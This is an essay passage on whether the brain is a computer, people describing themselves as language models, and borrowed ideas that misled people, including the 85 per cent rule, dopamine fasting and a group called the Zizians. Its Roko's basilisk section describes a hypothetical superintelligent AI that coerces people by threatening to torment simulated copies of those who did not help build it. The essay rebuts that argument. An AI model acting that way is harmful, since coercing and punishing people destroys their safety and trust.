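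The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is only about words. If "computer" means something like a laptop, which handles symbols one after another, the brain clearly isn't one. Computer scientists also apply the word to machines built from DNA or quantum particles, all of which could in theory compute anything computable. A person with pencil, paper and enough time could carry out the steps of any program, so Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the brain is literally a computer in this sense.

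Romain Brette, also a neuroscientist, replies that this argument relies too heavily on the words "in theory". An endless pile of electronic parts could in theory become a circuit for computing anything, but a pile of parts is not a computer. A computer must follow instructions, so Brette defines it as something programmable. He then asks who programs the brain. The surgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind did, but few neuroscientists now agree with him. Suggesting that the brain programs itself doesn't help much, since a cat can't program itself to play chess.

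Brette accepts that an educated person following written instructions is a computer in a trivial sense. This is a good answer to the argument from pencil and paper, which shows that people can calculate but leaves open whether they see or walk by calculating. But his definition excludes a basic pocket calculator, which certainly computes, because it can't be programmed. "The brain computes" might therefore be true even if "the brain is a computer" is false. Brette replies that obeying a mathematical law is not enough for computing, since the planets do that too and nobody thinks they work out their orbits step by step.

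The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta places the comparison of the brain to a computer between literal truth and mere metaphor. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, she argues that scientists use the comparison to simplify the brain, focusing on what it shares with a computer and ignoring the rest, including most of the biology. This makes the comparison useful, but it does not show that the brain really has, for example, a clean division between input, calculation and output.

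In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Sprevak answers that simplified descriptions can be literally true of things that compute. People say that a calculator adds, although addition applies to every pair of numbers and a calculator can handle only a limited number of digits. Likewise, a programmer describes a program by the code she wrote, although other software rearranges that code almost beyond recognition before the machine runs it. So a brain model's simplifications are no reason to think that the brain isn't computing.

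Chirimuuta concedes this much, but points to a difference between machines and living things. Engineers build a calculator so that its parts match the arithmetic, and they design digital machines so that the same program can run on different hardware. In living things, what a part does usually depends closely on what it is made of. Sprevak suggests that natural selection might have the same effect as an engineer's design, since animals that solve certain problems survive. That could explain why brains are good at solving problems, but it gives no reason to expect the separation between program and hardware that Chirimuuta doubts.

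Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that computation is a useful idea for understanding thought, but in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) they object to treating actual AI systems as models of the mind. Their main premise is a proof that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning the computing required grows too fast for any realistic machine. They conclude that near-future AI systems can be only "decoys", and that people who see themselves in these systems get a distorted picture of their own thinking.

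The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about what the system has to learn. Human behaviour might have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case. The theorem is also about human-like cognition as a whole, so it doesn't limit how well a machine can do any particular task. Carvalho and Lampinen, in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), are more hopeful. They think that models that can handle realistic problems can help scientists reach general theories of cognition, as long as the scientists also work out how the models succeed.

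### Thinking of oneself as a language model

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) gives a name to van Rooij and colleagues' worry about a distorted self-image. The term means "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model" (LLM), which writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word.

Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist in Milan, describes two ways the belief might spread. The first is analogical transfer, in which people notice that a language model writes much as they do and conclude that they must think much as it does. Looking for what two cases had in common helped the negotiation students, but here it may mislead, because two systems can produce similar sentences in very different ways. The second is metaphorical availability, in which terms such as "training data", "prompt" and "hallucination" become common and people have them ready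 to describe their own minds.

Both are easy to recognise in what people write about themselves. Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) reports that Arturo Nereu has read more than 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. He once got halfway through a book before realising he had already read it. He believes the books still shape his decisions, although he can't trace an idea to its source, and he sees a parallel with language models. But people forgot where they had learned things long before language models existed, so the parallel doesn't tell him much about how his memory works.

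An anonymous commenter in Hacker News' *LLMorphism* thread complained that Capraro defines LLMorphism as a biased belief and then hardly argues against it. The complaint is partly right. Capraro does give reasons, such as that people have bodies, feelings and responsibilities, and that similar output does not imply similar mechanisms. He also allows that people, like models, predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and he objects only to inflating these similarities into a general account of thought. But he proposes to measure LLMorphism with a questionnaire that asks whether people hold beliefs such as that human speech is next-token prediction. Someone who agreed after weighing the evidence carefully would get the same score as someone misled by a chatbot's fluency.

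The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz believes that human language is itself a language model, running alongside an older, wordless "animal" intelligence. His main argument, made in replies to readers of his newsletter, is that language models learn to produce language from text alone. He thinks it would be very surprising for text to contain everything needed to generate more if people produced language in some quite different way. He adds that people find predictable words easier to process. One reader objected that someone learning a language tries to work out what the speaker means, not which word comes next. Another asked how next-token prediction could explain scientists who invent new notations when the old ones fail.

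In *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Vincent Conitzer draw a more cautious conclusion. They point out that a machine's success shows what is enough for a task, not how people do it. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. The same objection applies to Barenholtz's argument. Language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child ever hears, so text may be enough for a model but not for a child. Bengio and Conitzer still suspect that people speak, and even reason, on autopilot far more than they like to think. Most people can find some support for this narrower claim in their own conversations.

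### Whether the description changes the thinking

*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports a study in which people rated their own ability to act and to feel, and how unique to humans they considered these abilities, before and after reading responses from a language model. Afterwards, the participants rated their own abilities more highly but considered them less uniquely human.

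In the first change, people credited themselves with more mind after interacting with the model, which is not what someone worried about LLMorphism would expect. The second is closer to Capraro's concern, though a person can think that machines also have feelings without thinking that she reasons like a machine. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the model's responses from the effect of answering the same questions twice. These ratings measure what people believe about their minds, which may have little to do with how well they use them.

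Capraro acknowledges that his further claims are conjectures. He expects people who hold the belief more strongly to see workers as more replaceable, to hold others less responsible for what they do, and to mistake fluent answers for understanding. He notes that nobody has yet directly measured how common the belief is or what effects it has. The evidence on its effects is mostly testimony. A reader on Hacker News reported that after learning how language models work, he began to explain people's thinking in the same terms, and wondered if it was like seeing falling blocks everywhere after too much Tetris. He did not say whether his reasoning had got better or worse.

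Research on teaching people other ideas about their own minds suggests that any effect would be small. In a 2019 experiment in 65 American schools, David Yeager and colleagues spent under an hour teaching teenagers that the brain is like a muscle and grows stronger with hard work. Students with weaker grades then scored 0.1 points higher, on a four-point scale, than similar students who had learned other facts about the brain. When Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies of such lessons in 2023, they found an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations, which they thought was probably due to flaws in the research. Oliver Genschow and colleagues reviewed 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, usually by giving them something to read. The experiments weakened the belief somewhat but showed little sign of changing people's behavior.

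Believing that the mind works like a language model could make people reason better or worse. A student who thinks that all reasoning is just producing plausible sentences may see no point in checking hers. Another may decide that her first answer probably came automatically and check it more carefully. An experimenter could test the effect by having some people read that thought works like a language model, others that it works like a muscle, and others something unrelated. A week later, without mentioning the reading, she could give them all problems with tempting wrong answers, such as the one about the large and small hospitals.

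## Cases in which borrowed ideas led people astray

Stories about borrowed ideas that did harm often leave out how the idea led to the harm. To count as a case, a story needs a record of who used the idea, what they inferred from it, and why the result was worse than a plausible alternative. Michael Trick's proposal at 26, which was refused, meets the first two conditions because he explained how he used the 37 per cent rule. It may not meet the third, because the woman might also have refused him if he had proposed at 28.

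None of the four cases below fully meets this standard. No one has measured any harm from the best-documented case. The most serious case involves six deaths, and its link between idea and action is the hardest to document.

### Getting 15 per cent of the answers wrong

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) calculates how difficult practice should be for a learner to improve as fast as possible. The learner makes a series of two-way choices. For example, it sees a patch of dots, most moving at random, and judges whether the rest are drifting left or right. After each answer, it adjusts itself slightly in the direction that reduces its errors. Programmers also use this method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks.

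Let Δ be the strength of the evidence in a problem, which is greater when more of the dots drift together, and let β be the learner's precision, which grows with skill. If random errors in the learner's perception follow a bell curve, its chance of a wrong answer is *F*(−βΔ), where *F*(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. At a given level of skill, the amount it learns from the problem is proportional to

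Δ × *p*(βΔ),

where *p* is the height of the curve. On a very hard problem, Δ is close to zero, and slightly better perception would still leave the learner guessing. On a very easy one, *p* is close to zero, because the learner would have been right anyway. The product is largest when βΔ = 1. The chance of a mistake is then *F*(−1), or 15.87 per cent, so the best accuracy is about 84 per cent, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85.

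That figure depends on the random errors following a bell curve. With two other error distributions, in which large errors are more common, the best accuracy is 82 per cent for one and 75 per cent for the other.

The exact number also matters little. The table uses their formula to compare how much practice the learner needs to reach a given skill level at different success rates.

| Correct answers during practice | 60% | 70% | 75% | 84% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
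|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice needed (best = 1) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

At any accuracy between 75 and 90 per cent, the learner needs at most 13 per cent more practice than the minimum. Keeping the problems equally hard as the learner improves slows it far more, because they soon become too easy to teach it much. The useful part of the result, which designers of video games with levels already knew, is therefore that practice should get harder as skill grows.

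Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated learners, one of which sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. All three learned best at or near the predicted rate. The researchers did not test the rule on people, and the indirect evidence they cite does not show that people learn fastest at 85 per cent. That evidence is that experimenters often set tasks so that participants get 80 to 85 per cent right, and that people who can choose a difficulty tend to pick a medium one.

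The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the number applies to every learner. An ideal Bayesian learner with a perfect memory would learn the same amount from a set of problems in any order, so starting with the easy ones wouldn't help it. Most school exercises also aren't choices between two answers. Guessing works half the time on a left-or-right question, but almost never when a student has to write the French for "hedgehog". Two students may also get 15 per cent of their answers wrong for different reasons. One may have waited a week since her last session, which is good for long-term memory, while the other may be working in a noisy room.

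The figure has nevertheless become advice for people. *A Functional Contextualist Approach to Mastery Learning in Vocational Education and Training* (2020) presents a failure rate of about 15 per cent as optimal for learners and credits it to "machine learning analysis". A teacher following this advice would probably do no harm, because the range of good failure rates is so wide.

*A Precision Computational Framework for sLORETA Neurofeedback in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) applies the 85 per cent rule to neurofeedback, in which patients get a reward when their measured brain activity crosses a threshold. The authors reason that the rule describes a normal population, so they subtract another 15 points to get a "70% rule" for patients with cognitive impairment. They then adjust the threshold so that patients earn the reward 70 per cent of the time.

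Wilson and colleagues' theory implies the opposite, that a less skilled learner should get easier problems, which keeps the best success rate the same. They also show that this rate does not change when part of the learner's error comes from noise that training cannot remove, as may be true of some patients. By their formula, practising at a 70 per cent success rate would take a third longer than at the best rate.

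This is the best-documented misuse of the four cases, because the inference is in print and contradicts its own source. That does not show that patients did worse. The model may not apply to neurofeedback at all, because crossing a threshold is not a choice between two options. A target of 70 per cent could even turn out to be a good one, but the subtraction gives no reason to expect that.

### Fasting from dopamine

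In the theory described in the previous section, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. People who go on a "dopamine fast" usually imagine instead that pleasures use up or wear out something in the brain that rest can restore. *A Literature Review on Holistic Well-Being and Dopamine Fasting* (2024) describes them giving up electronic devices, social contact and even food to let the brain "reset".

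The equation for prediction errors has no quantity that a fast could refill. It does make a prediction about habits, though. Suppose a woman's phone buzzes and she has learned to expect a message worth 1. If she hears the buzz and leaves the phone alone, the reward fails to arrive and her expectation falls. If it falls by a fifth each time, it will be about 0.11 after ten buzzes. If she instead spends a week in a cabin without the phone, she hears no buzzes and makes no errors, so her expectation is still 1 when she gets home. On this theory, people weaken a habit by meeting the trigger and not responding, and a retreat from all triggers teaches them nothing about those triggers. (Real habits are more stubborn than the equation, and often come back after a break or in a new place.)

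Cameron Sepah, the clinical psychologist who did most to popularise the practice in 2019, meant something closer to this. His version drew on cognitive behavioural therapy and included both keeping triggers out of reach and facing them without giving in. He recommended it for particular habits that cause trouble, such as gambling or compulsive internet use, and said people should not take the name literally.

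The name "dopamine fasting" seems to have made the practice worse. Someone who thinks her problem is dopamine, rather than gambling, may stop talking to her friends as well as gambling, because conversation is pleasant too. Critics cited in the review warn that long isolation or severe dieting could damage health.

The review also cites evidence that heavy use of social media, games and junk food can make the brain's reward system less sensitive. This claim is separate from the theory of prediction errors, and it could be true. But justifying a fast would also require evidence that a short break reverses the change.

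By the standard above, the inference is clear, but most of the people who made it are anonymous, and it isn't obvious that they ended up worse off. A person who leaves her phone in a drawer every Sunday may well sleep better, regardless of what she believes about her neurons. The case that people were led astray is much stronger for those who gave up food or company, since they could have changed only how they used their phones.

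### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that does enormous good and could do more by existing sooner. It might decide to punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them, because people who foresaw the punishment would help out of fear. If the argument were right, anyone who understood it would be in danger, so readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look.

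The argument draws on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision process everywhere that output matters, including in other people's predictions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone. But people who take both nearly always find the closed box empty, so timeless decision theory recommends taking only the closed box.

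The argument from Newcomb's problem to Roko's basilisk fails at several steps. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can model the person who chooses, but someone in 2010 could not model a superintelligence well enough for her expectations to depend on what it would really do. By the time the AI exists, she has already helped or not, so punishing her would only use up resources. The decision theory behind the argument also gives people a reason to refuse, because nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to give in.

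Another gap in the argument is that it covers only one possible AI. She could just as easily imagine one that punishes people for having rushed to build it. Unless she has a reason to think one of these AIs is more likely than the other, the two threats cancel out.

Most of the evidence for the distress is second-hand. In his post, Roko mentioned one unnamed person who had had nightmares about such punishments. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for five years, and stories spread that readers had panicked. Later writers dismissed these stories as exaggerated or unimportant. Some people may well have suffered, especially if they were already anxious, but nobody knows how many.

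The ban on discussing the basilisk is the best-recorded decision in the affair. Yudkowsky has since said that he did not think the argument worked and that he objected to someone spreading an idea they believed to be dangerous. But the ban made the basilisk famous. A short reply pointing out the missing steps in the argument would probably have frightened fewer people, and it would have given those who were frightened a rebuttal to read.

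### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a small group around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an alleged attack on a California landlord, Curtis Lind, who was killed in January 2025. The other four were a couple in Pennsylvania, and a border agent and another member who died in a shootout in Vermont. Through her lawyers, LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

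Each row of this table gives an accusation and either the accused person's position or the stage of the case on the latest date mentioned. No row reports a verdict.

| Person | Accusation | Response or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of the border agent, David Maland, in January 2025 | Pleaded not guilty; lawyers still exchanging evidence in September 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents in December 2022; providing the gun used to kill Maland | Denied killing her parents in an open letter in April 2025; charged with their murder in June 2026 |
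| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in January 2025 | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025 |
| Jack LaSota | Trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs in Maryland | Preparing to represent herself on a federal gun charge in November 2026 |

Much of this is in dispute. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that Youngblut could face the death penalty, and *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) reports that her lawyer has questioned the accuracy of the police accounts. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. The prosecutor thinks Zajko acted with others and may not have fired the gun. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he conceded there is no "smoking gun". LaSota has decided to do without a lawyer, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent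 self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports.

Accounts linking the group to decision theory come mainly from journalism and online commentary. LaSota wrote about decision theory on a blog. Longreads, introducing a Wired article on the group, names "timeless decision theory" and "Roko's basilisk" as terms that make the story hard to explain. A common explanation online is that members took from the theory a rule never to give in to a threat, whatever the consequences.

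Whether or not anyone in the group followed such a rule, it is easy to see how it could go wrong. Suppose giving in to a threat costs *g* and resisting costs *L* on average. If people would always threaten someone who gives in, but threaten a known resister only a share *q* of the time, a policy of resisting is better when

*q* × *L* < *g*.

Refusing to give in to threats works in the theory because the other side can predict the refusal. Suppose a robber wants a wallet containing $100, and fighting back causes injuries equivalent to losing $10,000 on average. A policy of always fighting back is better than handing over the wallet only if it prevents more than 99 per cent of robberies. But a stranger in an alley knows nothing about his victim's policies, so the policy is unlikely to deter him, and it leads to a fight over $100.

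This shows that the rule could lead to terrible decisions, but not that it led to these deaths. The allegations don't depend on the rule. According to the complaint described by Open Vallejo (2025), Snyder killed Lind to stop him from testifying against his former tenants. Hopkins (2025) reports that their case concerned an earlier assault in which Lind was badly wounded and shot two of his alleged attackers, one of whom died. If the allegation is true, the motive is an old one that can be explained without a theory of decisions. In the Pennsylvania case, the prosecutor described a family estrangement and an unanswered text from a mother who wanted to reconcile.

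Journalists disagree about which belief mattered most. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, gives the group one shared mission, stopping the rise of AI. ABC News also lists veganism, animal rights and gender identity. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected by marriage license, extreme ideology* links Snyder and Youngblut to a self-described "vegan Sith" ideology, named after the villains of Star Wars. Because the reports name so many beliefs, anyone who already dislikes one of them can blame it.

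The case involves named people and a dreadful result, but there is no clear record of an accused person reasoning from the theory to a killing. A trial could still produce one, such as a message written before one of the killings.

### Whether the ideas deserve some of the blame

The usual defence of the ideas is that people in distress, or in closed groups, will misuse whatever ideas are at hand. Plenty of historical cases support this. From the late 1950s until 1991, therapists at the Sullivan Institute in New York told patients to cut off their parents, and used psychoanalysis to justify it. Other groups have used scripture or Marxism. In all of them, isolation and loyalty to a leader seem to explain more of the harm than the doctrine does. Ratliff (2025), in *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians*, writes that most of the people in the story ended up dead, maimed, in jail or a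 mental hospital, or in hiding, which suggests that a great deal had gone wrong in the group besides its philosophy.

The fact that many thousands of people have read about timeless decision theory and hurt nobody is a weaker defense of it than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 would join a violent group anyway, and that an idea made this ten times as likely. Then 9,999 of every 10,000 readers would still be harmless, but the idea would be responsible for nine-tenths of the violence among them.

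Critics reply that theories prized for their counter-intuitive conclusions weaken people's habit of distrusting monstrous ones. Most people who reason their way to something monstrous conclude that they have made a mistake, even if they can't find it. This habit is sound because an argument with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right, has only a 35 per cent chance of being right overall. But a reader who has learned to give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and to admire people who accept strange results, may come to treat her own horror as one more bias to overcome.

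I think the critics are right about how borrowed ideas can lead people astray, but the effect is usually small, as the defenders say. Nearly everyone who accepts an odd answer to Newcomb's problem still treats other people decently, because their friends, colleagues and relatives would object if they didn't. This check fails when a closed group has also cut its members off from those people. The ideas would then be one of several causes, and nobody has measured how much they contribute.

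### Four kinds of error

The same few mistakes recur in these cases and in some milder ones from earlier sections.

| Error | Examples | A question that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation doesn't meet the idea's assumptions | Rejecting every partner before 26; fighting a robber to deter him | Which assumption, if false, would reverse the advice? |
| Someone moves a result from one kind of system to another | Setting students' failure rate from simulated networks | Has anyone tested it on the new kind? |
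| A technical word only renames an intuition | "Dopamine" for temptation; "overfitting" for evidence one dislikes | What does the word predict that the plain one doesn't? |
| A theorem licenses a choice already made | Christian's piles of paper | Would the opposite theorem have changed the choice? |

A single case can involve several mistakes. The basilisk argument assumes that people can predict a superintelligence, which they can't. The designers of the "70% rule" applied a result about simulated learners to patients, then subtracted from it in a way the theory doesn't support.

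The first two errors are easier to correct because someone can check an assumption or run an experiment. Renaming an intuition is harder to catch because the new word may come from a real theory that the speaker never uses. One could ask a woman who says she needs a dopamine fast whether she expects ignoring ten buzzes from her phone to help more than spending a week in a cabin without it. If she has no view, the word "dopamine" adds nothing to "I should look at my phone less".

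Using a theorem to justify what one is already doing is often harmless, as it was with Christian's piles. It becomes dangerous when guilt or fear was the person's best reason to stop, because the theorem relieves that feeling without making the choice any better.
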